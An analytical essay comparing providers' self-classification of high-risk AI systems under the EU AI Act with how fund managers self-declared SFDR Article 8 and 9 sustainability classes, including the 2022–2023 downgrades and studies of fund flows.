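# Self-declared risk categories for AI systems and the lessons of sustainable-fund labelling

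## What a self-declared risk category is

A self-declared risk category is a class, defined in a law or a company's policy, that a firm assigns to its own product without prior approval by an authority. The class determines the firm's duties or what customers think they are buying, and often both. Fund managers in the European Union have classed their products this way since March 2021, when the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) began to apply. Companies that sell AI systems in the EU will soon do the same under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act calls whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name the "provider". The provider judges whether the system is "high-risk" and, if so, takes on a long list of duties. Some AI developers also write their own categories in safety policies that tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do.

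When a firm declares its own risk category, an authority can still ask for its reasoning, disagree with it and impose a penalty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for the judgement and leave supervision to market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. But the product can reach buyers before an authority checks the classification, if one ever does.

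### Licences, certificates, ratings and disclosure duties

Funds need a licence, which is a permission that an authority grants before a firm may trade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2088 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the SFDR, defines a UCITS, the standard European retail fund, as an undertaking authorised under a separate directive. The SFDR does not require a similar authorisation for the fund's sustainability class.

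With a third-party certificate, an outside body examines the product against written requirements and can refuse to pass it. The AI Act also requires some high-risk systems to be assessed by a "notified body", an officially designated testing organisation, before they reach the market. An amending regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for some of these assessments. That responsibility covers only systems already classified as high-risk, and providers classified most of those themselves.

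A rating agency grades a product or a company by the agency's own method. The company may pay for the grade but cannot choose it.

A self-declared category is hardest to distinguish from a plain disclosure duty, under which the firm publishes facts and readers draw their own conclusions. In *Bridging the sustainability information gap*, a Leiden doctoral thesis, Hartman-Ohnesorge (2026) explains that a label needs criteria or thresholds because buyers rely on the label itself, while a disclosure regime needs full and comparable data because buyers judge for themselves. The European Green Bond is a label in this sense because an issuer qualifies only if the activities it finances meet the thresholds of the Taxonomy, the EU's classification of environmentally sustainable activities.

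The SFDR's drafters intended it as a disclosure regime. In April 2021 the Commission warned that disclosure under the regulation's sustainability articles was not enough to show that a fund met a client's sustainability preferences. Fund managers used their article numbers as quality labels in marketing anyway, as Verena Ross, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority, acknowledged in a May 2022 speech. Carmignac's *Article 9*, a page for professional clients, describes the SFDR as a law that "requires asset managers to classify funds into categories". So a self-declared category can arise without any legislature intending one, whenever buyers treat a firm's choice of disclosure form as a judgment on the product.

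### The three fund classes of the SFDR

The three classes take their names from articles of the regulation. Article 6 applies to every product. It requires the manager to describe how it takes sustainability risks into account in its investment decisions, or explain why they are irrelevant. These risks are environmental, social or governance events that could damage an investment's value. An "Article 6 fund" makes no further sustainability claim. Article 8 adds duties for a product that promotes environmental or social characteristics, "among other characteristics", provided the companies it invests in follow good governance practices. The manager must explain how the fund meets those characteristics. Article 9 covers a product that has sustainable investment as its objective, and the manager must explain how the fund will attain it. The industry calls Article 8 funds "light green" and Article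 9 funds "dark green".

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "sustainable investment", which the regulation defines by three conditions. The investment must contribute to an environmental or social objective, do no significant harm to any such objective, and go to companies with good governance. The definition sets no figure for any of them. Hartman-Ohnesorge shows that this was deliberate: the EU's financial supervisors accepted in 2020 that tying the definition to the Taxonomy would have made funds easier to compare, but the looser wording allowed a wider range of activities. According to Partiti's *From Disclosures to Classification Regime and Sustainability Due Diligence*, the Commission later confirmed that managers may choose their own framework for identifying sustainable investments if they can show how it satisfies the definition. The EU is now rewriting the regulation, and the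 Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the member states' text for the negotiations.

### The risk classes of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, sorts AI systems into four levels. The top level covers nine practices that the law bans, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. High-risk systems, the next level, are legal but carry duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly carry transparency duties. All other systems are minimal risk and have no specific obligations.

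The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* gives the amended wording of the two routes by which a system can enter the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an outside assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating a borrower's credit. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, a provider whose system falls on this list may still conclude that the system poses no significant risk.

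On both routes, a system's class depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider can therefore change a system's class by changing the description. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which are meant to limit this, a company that presents a tool as good for nearly everything cannot keep it out of the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service.

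The law covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter, with a higher category for "models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in that category once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The high-risk class therefore has no record comparable to the SFDR's more than five years of declarations, so any lesson from the funds for that part of the AI Act is a forecast.

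### Why legislators leave the choice to firms

Wesley Horion, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, regards self-assessment under the AI Act as a deliberate choice that keeps administrative burdens down and spares providers an outside examination just to learn which class they are in. There are also many products and few people to inspect them. When the European Commission proposed to amend the Act, it reported delays in designating both the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The technical standards were late as well. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) records two missed deadlines in 2025 and a single published standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. If the law had required approval of every classification, providers would have had to wait for these authorities and bodies to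 be designated.

The firm also knows its product better than any outsider. A provider knows what its AI system is for, and a fund manager knows how the fund picks its shares. An inspector who had to classify either product would start by asking the firm.

That same knowledge makes the arrangement fragile. Hartman-Ohnesorge treats the relation between investor and fund manager as a principal-agent problem, where the manager (the agent) acts on behalf of the investor (the principal) but may not serve the investor's interests. The problem can arise only when the agent knows more than the principal and the two want different things. Self-declaration gives the decision to the better-informed side, the firm. This would do little harm if the firm did not care about the answer, but one answer is usually worth money to it.

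People who know a product well may still struggle to classify it under the law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) tested a web tool they had built to lead users through the AI Act's classification rules. The participants were 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven each classified a real system under observation, and 67 worked alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product law applied and already required an outside assessment. The observed users also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules defined differently (lawmakers reworded the Act's definition in July 2026). The study recorded difficulty and confidence but not wrong answers, so it gives no error rate. Still, some users struggled even though they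 had definitions and worked examples available and no obvious reason to cheat.

### Over-declaration, under-declaration, ambiguity and enforcement lag

Over-declaration, or label inflation, means claiming a category that attracts customers without having the qualities they think it signifies. When this becomes common, customers can learn little from the category. For example, a fund over-declares if it discloses under Article 9 while holding oil and coal investments, as Partiti reports some products do.

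Under-declaration means claiming a lower risk category than the product warrants, to avoid duties or scrutiny. For example, a company under-declares if it describes its software as a filing aid when the software in practice decides which applicants a recruiter sees.

A rule is ambiguous when its terms are loose enough that honest firms can put the same product in different categories. For example, two fund managers with identical portfolios may disagree in good faith about whether their holdings are "sustainable investments". Ambiguity may decrease as the rule is used. Schnitzer and colleagues find more interpretive uncertainty in the AI Act than in the EU's medical-device rules, which also sort products by risk, and suggest that decades of regulatory practice explain the difference.

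Enforcement lag is the time between when a rule takes effect and the first checks or penalties that could correct a wrong declaration. If a fund adopts the wrong class on the day a rule takes effect and its supervisor first checks two years later, the fund will have been sold under that class for two years.

These problems make each other worse. When a term is vague, a firm can choose the reading that suits it, because a self-serving reading is hard to tell from a sincere one. If the supervisor is slow to object, that reading can become market practice, and the supervisor then has to get a whole industry to change.

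### Which answer pays

A fund manager gains customers by claiming a higher category. An AI provider usually saves money by claiming a lower one.

Hartman-Ohnesorge explains the mechanism in funds through demand. Investors want sustainable products, so a manager has reason to present a product as more sustainable than it is in order to win or keep clients. For AI systems, the main motive is cost. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which is campaigning for lighter rules, cites a Commission analysis under which a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that. People have disputed such figures since the Act was a proposal. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller defends a higher estimate, in the hundreds of thousands of euros, that includes a quality management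 system. Commission staff reply that most companies already have one and that counting it would mislead. Both sides' figures make the lower risk class cheaper.

Both incentives are partly offset by other pressures. Articles 8 and 9 bring extra paperwork and a risk of being caught mislabelling a fund, and in 2022 many managers moved funds down from Article 9 to Article 8. An AI provider faces fines for breaking the Act, and some customers, such as hospitals, may prefer a supplier that accepts the high-risk duties. These pressures should produce some exceptions, but they do not look strong enough to reverse the general direction in either market.

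The direction of a false declaration also affects who is likely to notice it. An over-declared fund advertises its claim, so a journalist or a rival can compare the claim with the fund's holdings. The provider of an under-declared AI system makes no claim that anyone would think to test. Providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption must at least document their reasoning and register the system. A provider who decides that its system falls outside the Annex III list altogether does not have to do either, so an authority may never learn that there was a decision to review.

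Buyers also have different incentives. An investor in a dark green fund wants the description to be true. An employer that buys recruitment software takes on its own duties if the system is high-risk, so it has some reason to accept a lower risk category. The job applicant, who bears the risk of a bad decision, has no part in the sale.

Over-declaration and under-declaration also damage the category in different ways. Over-declaration fills the top class with systems that don't belong there, until membership means little. Under-declaration leaves out systems that do belong, so a buyer can conclude nothing from a system's absence, though the systems that remain may well deserve their place.

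### The question and the cases

The history of sustainable-fund labelling includes inflated claims, vague terms, late supervision and a rewrite of the rules. Some of these may recur with AI, some may happen in reverse, and some may have depended on conditions specific to funds. Because the incentives differ, a first guess is that under-declaration will replace label inflation. The difference in incentives gives no reason to expect clearer terms or quicker supervision, since those depend on drafting and staffing.

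The SFDR is the natural place to look for evidence because it covers a whole market, and because the classes, the changes of class and the money that followed them can all be measured. Fund labels that set their criteria first show, by contrast, how much of the trouble came from missing thresholds. Among the AI cases, the high-risk class is legally the most similar to the fund classes but has no track record. New York City's law on automated hiring tools helps fill that gap because it already applies and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The computing threshold for general-purpose models replaces an adjective with a number, which should remove most of the ambiguity but leave the incentive in place. AI developers' own safety policies are the extreme case because the firm both defines the category and decides whether its model has reached it.

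## The rush into Article 8 and Article 9 and the retreat, 2021 to 2023

From 10 March 2021, every fund on sale in the EU had to disclose under Article 6, 8 or 9. The SFDR had no transition period for products already on the market, so managers had to classify their existing funds as well as new ones. They did this without the detailed disclosure rules, which did not apply until January 2023. At first, managers mostly moved funds into higher classes. Then, in little more than three months around the end of 2022, they moved 307 funds out of Article 9, the highest class.

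### How a disclosure duty became a label

A fund could very easily fall under Article 8. In July 2021 the Commission answered questions about the article, and its answers are included in the *Consolidated questions and answers (Q&A) on the SFDR* (2023), published by the European Supervisory Authorities (ESMA, the securities regulator, and its sister bodies for banking and for insurance and pensions). On the Commission's reading, a fund "promotes" environmental or social characteristics if its name, factsheet, advertising or investment policy gives the impression that its investments take them into account. The Commission set no minimum share of the portfolio that must serve the promoted characteristic. A fund whose manager only weighs sustainability risks stays in Article 6, but one that excludes tobacco companies and presents that exclusion as part of its policy comes under Article 8.

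Article 8's breadth makes sense for a disclosure duty. The Commission described the article as a measure against greenwashing, meaning false or misleading impressions of how sustainable a product is, and a rule with that aim has to cover hints as well as explicit claims. But the same breadth makes Article 8 a poor mark of quality, because a manager can bring almost any fund under it by adding an exclusion and mentioning that exclusion.

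The Commission, like the managers, treated the articles as grades. Its July 2021 answer called them "two distinct product categories" and described Article 8 funds as less ambitious than Article 9 funds. It added that the distinction was key to giving investors access to products ambitious enough for their preferences. Managers could fairly conclude from this that the EU had ranked the two. The Commission also knew that Article 8 required little. According to the law firm Linklaters' note *EU SFDR Commission publishes Q&A with replies to questions from ESAs*, it had already signalled that it would look at minimum sustainability requirements for Article 8 products.

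Since 2 August 2022, EU rules have required advisers to ask clients about their sustainability preferences and to look for products that fit. A client can ask for a minimum share of sustainable investments, a minimum share aligned with the Taxonomy, or a fund that considers its main adverse impacts. A fund's article number isn't enough to show that it meets any of these requests, but it gave advisers a convenient first filter. The Dutch financial regulator, AFM (2023), concluded in a November 2023 position paper that managers, distributors and investors all wanted simple categories and were using the articles as such.

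In early 2023, ESMA complained that some managers used Articles 8 and 9 as "proxy labels for communication purposes", as quoted by IPE (2023), a magazine for pension investors. ESMA pointed out that the SFDR lacked the requirements usually attached to a label, and it saw a risk of greenwashing while demand for sustainable products stayed strong. IPE also described a wider worry that investors would think the EU had checked and approved the funds.

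In autumn 2023, the AFM issued guidance to firms with examples based on situations it had met in practice. New Private Markets' *Dutch financial watchdog warns against use of SFDR terms to promote products* describes two. One firm stated on its website that it invested in funds "under the SFDR Article 9 label", a claim the AFM said was based on a "non-existent label". Another had designed a green "SFDR Article 8" seal and placed it beside its funds. The AFM objected that the seal suggested an outside body had verified the funds. It called any promotional use of the classes "undesirable".

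By then the regulators disagreed about how to fix the problem. The AFM wanted to abolish the two articles as categories and replace them with proper labels. Its French counterpart, the AMF, had proposed keeping them and adding minimum environmental requirements, arguing that savers already took them as a guarantee. Both positions imply that a warning to stop using the articles as labels would not be enough.

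### The climb into Article 8

*Article 8 Funds Shed Another €28.7bn* (Bioy, 2022), from the fund research company Morningstar, reported that 383 funds changed class in the third quarter of 2022. Managers moved 342 of them up: 315 from Article 6 to Article 8, 20 from Article 8 to Article 9, and seven directly from Article 6 to Article 9. They moved the other 41 down from Article 9 to Article 8.

So more than nine in ten upgrades were to Article 8, the class that had no minimum. At the end of that September, Article 8 funds held 48.3% of EU fund assets and Article 9 funds 5.2%. Assets in the two classes together had grown by almost 3% over the quarter, to €4.30 trillion, although prices fell and investors withdrew more money than they put in. Bioy attributes the growth to new funds and reclassified ones, so a good part of the increase in "sustainable" assets was money that had already been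 in the same funds.

New products followed the same pattern. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023), a review of the fourth quarter of 2022, reports that the two classes made up 45% to 62% of the funds launched in each quarter since spring 2021.

Managers did very different things to earn an upgrade. Amundi moved a North American index fund into Article 8 after switching it from an ordinary index to a climate benchmark, which changes what the fund must buy. Several large BlackRock funds, one of them with €4.6 billion in European shares, moved up in the same period. Morningstar reports that three broadly diversified BlackRock strategies had begun to apply the firm's baseline screens for the region and to seek more exposure to companies with good sustainability credentials. The difference could be harder to see when a fund moved from Article 8 to Article 9. ABN EdenTree European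 Sustainable Equities had looked for companies that were leading or improving on environmental, social and governance practice when it was an Article 8 fund. As an Article 9 fund, it aimed for sustainable businesses that help to deliver a cleaner, healthier and safer world, though many companies would fit both descriptions.

Article 8 required so little that a fund could honestly upgrade to it with a few binding exclusions. Such funds met the rule but fell short of what buyers understood it to mean. In a 2022 study, the AFM found that most sustainable investors wanted their money to bring about change, and it saw no meaningful quality threshold in Article 8 that would ensure this. Managers could therefore comply with the law and still sell Article 8 funds on the strength of an impact the category did not require.

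### A full portfolio of an undefined thing

Article 9 looked more precise than Article 8 because the regulation defines its central term, "sustainable investment", but each of the definition's three conditions leaves a gap. The regulation mentions energy use, waste and greenhouse gas emissions only as examples of ways to measure an environmental contribution. To test for harm, managers have to consider a list of adverse-impact indicators, but Morningstar notes that regulators set no threshold for significant harm on any of them. The definition also refers to investment in an "economic activity", while most funds buy shares in companies that carry on several activities.

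This mattered more because holding some sustainable investments was not enough for an Article 9 fund. The European supervisors asked the Commission early in 2021 whether such a fund had to hold only sustainable investments or just a minimum share. The Commission's answer, published that July, allowed other holdings only for specific purposes such as hedging or liquidity, and even those had to meet minimum safeguards. The law firm Debevoise told clients in *European Commission Q&A on Sustainable Finance Disclosures Regulation* (2021) that Article 9 products could make only sustainable investments.

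Many managers do not seem to have acted on this. In September 2022, according to Morningstar, 43.4% of the Article 9 funds that reported a minimum share of sustainable investments promised less than half. Their actual holdings may have been higher, but these minimums were low for funds that were supposed to hold little besides sustainable investments.

Pressure on fund managers grew during 2022. In May the Commission stated that the assets of an Article 9 fund "must qualify" as sustainable investments, and that a fund holding badly governed companies was in breach. Morningstar reports that ESMA repeated the point over the summer. From 1 January 2023 managers had to use standard templates for the documents they give investors before a sale, and these prominently display the percentage of sustainable investments. Managers who had relied on the words "sustainable investment objective" now had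 to state a percentage and describe how they had reached it.

The supervisors knew that the number had no agreed basis. On 9 September 2022 they sent the Commission more questions, including whether a company with one beneficial activity among several counts wholly or only partly as a sustainable investment. The Commission replied on 5 April 2023. During the three most important months of that wait, managers were preparing or using documents that committed them to portfolios almost entirely of sustainable investments, without knowing how the Commission thought they should count those investments.

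### Counting the same fund twice

Managers had settled on two main methods. The whole-company method, which Morningstar calls "pass-fail", counts a holding in full if the company earns at least a set share of its revenue from beneficial activities. The revenue-share method counts the holding only in proportion to the company's revenue from those activities. Under both methods, the company must also pass the harm and governance tests.

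A hypothetical €100 million fund has clean energy as its objective. It holds four companies in equal amounts, and all four pass the harm and governance tests. The manager using the whole-company method has set the threshold at 20% of revenue.

| Holding (€25 million each) | Revenue from qualifying activities | Counted by whole company | Counted by revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine maker | 100% | €25 million | €25 million |
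| Grid equipment supplier | 60% | €25 million | €15 million |
| Engineering group | 30% | €25 million | €7.5 million |
| Materials company | 20% | €25 million | €5 million |
| Whole fund | | €100 million (100%) | €52.5 million (52.5%) |

The whole portfolio counts as sustainable investment under the first method, so the manager can declare the fund under Article 9, but €47.5 million of the same portfolio does not count under the second. That money is in ordinary shares, which the exception for hedging and liquidity does not cover, so the fund belongs in Article 8. The manager can also get both answers from the whole-company method alone. If the threshold rises from 20% of revenue to 25%, the materials company no longer qualifies, the sustainable share falls to 75%, and the fund is back in Article 8.

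It is reasonable to judge a company as a whole, because a shareholder cannot buy only the wind division of an engineering group, and the group may use new capital wherever it likes. It is also reasonable to count only the relevant share of revenue, because the definition refers to activities, and counting the whole group gives a fund credit for business that contributes nothing to the objective. Morningstar found that managers using revenue shares typically reported 20% to 40% sustainable investments, while those counting whole companies typically reported 60% to 80%, and occasionally 100%.

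The whole-company method can also give a lower figure than counting by activity. In July 2024 the European Supervisory Authorities published worked examples that scored three imaginary funds both ways. One fund scored 33.3% by company and 23.4% by activity, another scored 60% by both methods, and the third, a bond fund, scored 0% by company and 75% by activity.

The bond fund's score depends on whether its investments are counted by company or by activity. Half of its money is in a company with two equal activities, one of which does significant harm. The other half is in a company that fails the governance test, partly because of its tax record. Both companies fail, so the fund scores zero if it counts by company. But the bonds finance ring-fenced activities, whose money is kept apart from the rest of the company's business. If the fund counts by activity, the harmless half of the first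 company contributes 25% and the second company's single activity contributes 50%, for a total of 75%. The supervisors presented both calculations as ways to apply the same legal definition.

Real funds varied in much the same way. Morningstar compared 11 exchange-traded funds (funds traded on a stock exchange like shares) that tracked large-company versions of one type of climate index and had similar portfolios. In September 2022, the minimum share of sustainable investments that their managers promised ranged from 1% to 80%. By December the range was 5% to 50%, and only four of the 11 had kept their earlier figure. Some of this spread reflects how cautious each manager wanted to be, since these were minimum commitments, but the figure was still of little use to a buyer comparing the funds.

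The strict reading of Article 9 also led managers to measure sustainability more loosely. Morningstar observed that whole-company counting became the most common approach after ESMA's clarification, because managers saw it as the only way to reach 100% sustainable investments. Regulators had tightened the rule on how much of a portfolio must qualify but left open what counted as qualifying, so managers could keep their Article 9 classification by using a looser definition.

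### The retreat from Article 9

Other managers gave up the class. AXA Investment Managers had downgraded 21 funds by the autumn of 2022 and planned to move 24 more. It told Morningstar that the meaning of "sustainable investment" was still open to interpretation, that European regulators had given no guidance on it, and that the firm had decided to act before the January rules applied.

Managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8 between the end of September 2022 and early January 2023, according to Morningstar. These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of all Article 9 assets. The number of Article 9 funds fell by less, from 1,080 to 891, because managers were also launching new Article 9 funds and upgrading existing funds to Article 9. Article 9 funds' share of EU fund assets fell from 5.2% to 3.3%.

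These figures are often cited as fourth-quarter downgrades, but they also include the first days of January 2023. The 20 largest downgrades from those days came to about €58 billion, a third of the total. A later news article by Morningstar (2023) gives €170.1 billion for the same 307 funds, a difference of under 3% that it does not explain. The article also describes the move as 40% of funds. That should be 40% of assets, since 307 is about 28% of the 1,080 funds in the class at the end of September. It reports a further €99 billion of downgrades for January, but adding this to the original figure would count some funds twice because both include the start of that month.

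The biggest names in European fund management led the downgrades from Article 9. Amundi downgraded 51 funds holding €34.2 billion, and BlackRock downgraded 16 holding €26.4 billion. The largest fund downgraded was Pictet's Global Megatrend Selection, which held €10.4 billion and invests across 12 themes. More surprisingly, BlackRock's iShares Global Clean Energy fund also left Article 9, as did a Lyxor fund that bought corporate green bonds.

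Funds that track an index made up 41% of the downgrades by number, and nearly all of those followed one of two climate benchmarks defined in EU law. A Paris-aligned benchmark must have a carbon footprint at least 50% below that of the market it draws on, and it excludes many fossil fuel companies. A climate-transition benchmark needs a footprint only 30% lower and has looser exclusions. Both must reduce emissions by at least 7% a year. This created a difficulty for managers because neither benchmark was designed to contain only "sustainable investments" as the SFDR defines them. Index funds' share of Article 9 assets fell from 24.1% in September to 5.1% by mid-January.

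### The Commission's answer of April 2023

The Commission replied that the definition does not prescribe how to determine an investment's contribution, and that managers may measure it for a whole company as well as for an activity. Managers "must carry out their own assessment for each investment" and disclose their assumptions. The Commission called this a policy choice that gave managers more responsibility, and it advised them to be cautious.

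It did clarify that a company's plan to stop doing harm in future would not necessarily be enough to pass the harm test today. The European Commission's *Amendments to answers to questions on the interpretation of Regulation (EU) 2019/2088* (2023), which revised the 2021 answer, kept the rule that an Article 9 fund's assets must qualify as sustainable investments, apart from those held for purposes such as hedging and liquidity. Each manager could still decide which assets qualified, but had to explain the choice.

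The reply was less strict for climate index funds. A fund that passively tracks either EU climate benchmark counts as having sustainable investments as its objective, with no further proof, while an actively managed fund that aims to cut carbon emissions has to explain why it qualifies. Managers of some Paris-aligned funds promised to hold as little as 5% of the portfolio in sustainable investments, yet under the new answer those funds could all be classified under Article 9, which was meant for funds that hold almost only sustainable investments.

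The Commission's answer came too late for the managers who had downgraded their index funds over the winter. Some had told Morningstar that they would return to Article 9 if regulators confirmed that the benchmarks qualified, but it is unclear how many did. The answer suited two Nordic managers. DNB Asset Management had chosen to keep its funds in Article 9 until the Commission answered, and Danske Invest seems to have done the same.

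A manager still had reasons to hesitate before moving a fund back to Article 9. In the covering letter to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers pursuant to article 16b(5) of the founding Regulations* (2023), the director general John Berrigan asked the supervisors to warn readers that the answers created no new obligations and that only the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law authoritatively. A manager who moved a fund back would be relying on an opinion that a court could reject, from a body that had just amended its earlier opinion. Questions were still arriving in June 2025, when ESMA was asked which holdings count as "hedging and liquidity" in an Article 9 fund. ESMA's *Article 9 financial products* (2025) records that the authority forwarded the question to the Commission.

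### Exposed greenwashing or caution

The most obvious explanation for the downgrades is that managers had been caught: they had sold funds in the top class while nobody asked for numbers, and left when the templates required them. The timing fits, since so much of the money moved in the first days of January. The long delay fits too. The requirement to hold only sustainable investments had been public since July 2021, so a manager who kept a fund in Article 9 for another year while promising less than half in sustainable investments can hardly blame a sudden change in the rules. The portfolios also contained investments an ordinary buyer might not expect. At the end of 2022, a third of Article 9 funds had more than 5% of their assets in companies involved in fossil fuels, although Morningstar attributes much of this to utilities and oil companies in transition, and to green bonds from issuers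 that still burn coal or gas.

The other reading is that careful managers gave up the Article 9 label because they could not tell what it would require of them. Boya Wang, a Morningstar analyst, attributed the downgrades mainly to the 100% requirement, combined with managers' caution while the definition and the method of calculation were uncertain. The index funds are the best evidence for this reading. Equity funds accounted for about 90% of the downgraded assets, and funds tracking the two climate benchmarks made up almost half of that. Roughly two-fifths of the downgraded assets were therefore in a type of fund that the Commission placed in Article 9 automatically a few months later.

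Even this evidence has limits. The Commission's answer put the trackers in their class without any test of what they held. The supervisors had also said in November 2022 that the standards for climate-transition benchmarks would not be strict enough to meet the definition until they were tightened at the end of that year. By that standard, a fund tracking one of those benchmarks had been in the wrong class for most of 2022, and it was leaving the class at about the time it became eligible for it.

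The other three-fifths were mostly broad share and bond funds with active managers, and a change of class does not show whether such a fund had greenwashed or its manager was merely cautious. The law allows a great many defensible methods of counting sustainable investments. A critic would have to show that the fund's holdings failed on all of them, while a defender would need only one reasonable method on which they passed, which is not hard to find. I cannot give a precise split, but the record supports the modest conclusion that caution explains most of the index-fund downgrades, while a good many active managers had claimed a class whose published conditions they were not promising to meet.

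### Managers who claimed too little

Some managers went further and claimed less than their funds could support, a form of under-declaration that the industry calls "greenbleaching". They did so to avoid the legal and reputational risk of a claim that a regulator or journalist might later judge by a stricter method.

In September 2022, UBS promised at least 80% sustainable investments in two funds that tracked Paris-aligned indexes. By December it had cut that minimum to 20% without changing the funds' design. UBS told Morningstar that new regulatory guidance, talks with distributors and a review of its practices had led it to take a more cautious and uniform approach across its range. Outsiders cannot tell whether 80% was too high or 20% too low, because each figure could be right under some method.

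A few funds look like clearer cases of under-declaring. Morningstar found three Article 8 funds, two of them run by GP Bullhound, whose managers promised 100% sustainable investments. On that promise they could apparently have declared under Article 9, where only 36 funds made the same commitment. Their managers may have had other reasons to stay in Article 8, or may have been very loose about what they counted as sustainable.

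Between September and December 2022, however, managers raised the promised minimum more often than they lowered it. They raised it in 18.2% of Article 9 funds and lowered it in 13.5%. For Article 8 funds, the figures were 15.3% and 11.4%. Morningstar describes a split in the industry between firms that promised as much as they could, to look good to distributors and investors, and firms that promised as little as they could without losing business.

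Fund managers, then, do not always claim too much. Managers in the same market over-declared when an article number required little of them and helped to sell funds, and under-declared once the number came with a written commitment. Greenbleaching can also keep buyers from funds that would suit them. An adviser whose client wants at least half of a fund in sustainable investments will pass over one that promises 20%, even if it holds 60%.

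### What remained in the two classes

After the downgrades, the Article 9 class was more demanding on average but still did not clearly meet its own standard. In January 2023, 63% of the Article 9 funds that reported a figure promised more than 70% sustainable investments, up from 47% in September 2022. Only 6.3% promised 90% or more, so a buyer still could not assume that nearly everything in an Article 9 fund was a sustainable investment.

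The funds that left Article 9 moved into Article 8, which grew from 8,459 funds at the end of September 2022 to 9,717 in mid-January 2023. Its share of EU fund assets rose from 48.3% to 52.2%. A class that already held funds with a few exclusions now also held clean-energy funds, climate index funds and former Article 9 funds with billions of euros in them. Its breadth still draws complaints. Article 8 does not forbid investment in conventional weapons makers or fossil fuel-related companies, and *Article 8 ETFs retain arms, fossil fuel exposure, research shows* (Mitra, 2026) reports that most Article 8 exchange-traded share funds still invested in both, according to research by The Justice Company, an initiative that applies human rights standards to investing.

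The retreat was barely visible in the combined total for the two classes, because a fund downgraded from Article 9 to Article 8 still counted towards it. Together, the classes held 53.5% of EU fund assets at the end of September 2022 and 55.5% at the end of December. Their share was 58% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2026).

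## What the fund categories changed in money flows and portfolios

Scherer and Hasaj report in *Green Labelling*, an article for the EDHEC business school's climate institute, that Article 8 and Article 9 equity funds have taken in over three times as much new money as ordinary equity funds since 2019. They count this as a success for the SFDR. But no fund had an SFDR class until March 2021, so some of that money arrived before the labels existed. Investors may have liked green funds enough to buy them under any rule.

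To attribute any change to the categories, a researcher has to estimate what the same funds would have done without them. Several teams have done this, mostly with the same statistical method, and their published conclusions seem to contradict each other. Some of the contradictions shrink when the numbers are compared directly.

### How a difference-in-differences study works

The method compares two groups before and after an event that affects only one of them, or affects one much more. Suppose green funds' monthly inflows rose from 1.0% of their assets before a new rule to 1.3% after it, while ordinary funds' inflows rose from 0.4% to 0.6%, perhaps because share prices were rising. The researcher subtracts the ordinary funds' rise of 0.2 percentage points from the green funds' rise of 0.3, and attributes the remaining 0.1, rather than the full 0.3, to the rule. The method is named after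 this difference between two differences.

The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the rule. They also have to assume that nothing else affected only one group at the same time, and that nobody reacted to the rule before the "after" period began.

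The effects of the SFDR categories on fund sales and holdings are hard to isolate. Managers choose the class, so Article 8 and Article 9 funds may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their sales and holdings. Every fund sold in the EU has some duties under the regulation, so there are no unaffected funds in the EU to compare them with, and funds elsewhere face different politics and markets. The date from which to measure the effects is also debatable. Managers could start adjusting their portfolios when lawmakers adopted the regulation in November 2019, but buyers could not see a fund's class until March 2021.

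### Whether money followed the classes

*The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,582 funds on sale in Europe. It compared flows into Article 8 and Article 9 funds with flows into Article 6 funds from June 2020 to December 2021, nine months either side of the start date. It adjusted for each fund's past returns, age and investment type, and for changes in demand for funds that already had an explicit sustainability mandate.

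The fund categories had no detectable effect on money flows. After March 2021, the monthly flow into Article 8 funds rose by 0.04% of assets relative to Article 6 funds, and the flow into Article 9 funds fell by 0.06%. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Article 9 funds attracted more money than Article 8 funds, and Article 8 funds more than Article 6 funds, but this was already true before the categories existed.

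The result is more precise for Article 8 funds than for Article 9 funds, which are a much smaller group. Over a year, the margin of error runs from a loss of just under 1% of assets to a gain of just under 2% for Article 8, and from a loss of almost 5% to a gain of more than 3% for Article 9. For Article 9, there could therefore be an undetected effect large enough to matter to a fund manager.

Spaans, Derwall and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, found that Article 8 and Article 9 funds in their equity sample gained a statistically significant 0.96 percentage points of annual flow over Article 6 funds, or about one euro a year for every hundred already in the fund. This seems to contradict Allcott and colleagues, but the figure is within their margin of error for Article 8. When Allcott and colleagues looked at equity funds alone, their estimate for Article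 8 was higher, at about 2.5 points a year, though only weakly significant. The two teams disagree about whether the effect is zero, but neither found a large effect from the label, which managers were putting on their websites.

Spaans and colleagues also found that retail investors responded to the classes, while institutional investors, such as pension funds, did not. They suggest that institutions may already have been able to tell which funds were sustainable, or may not have believed the label.

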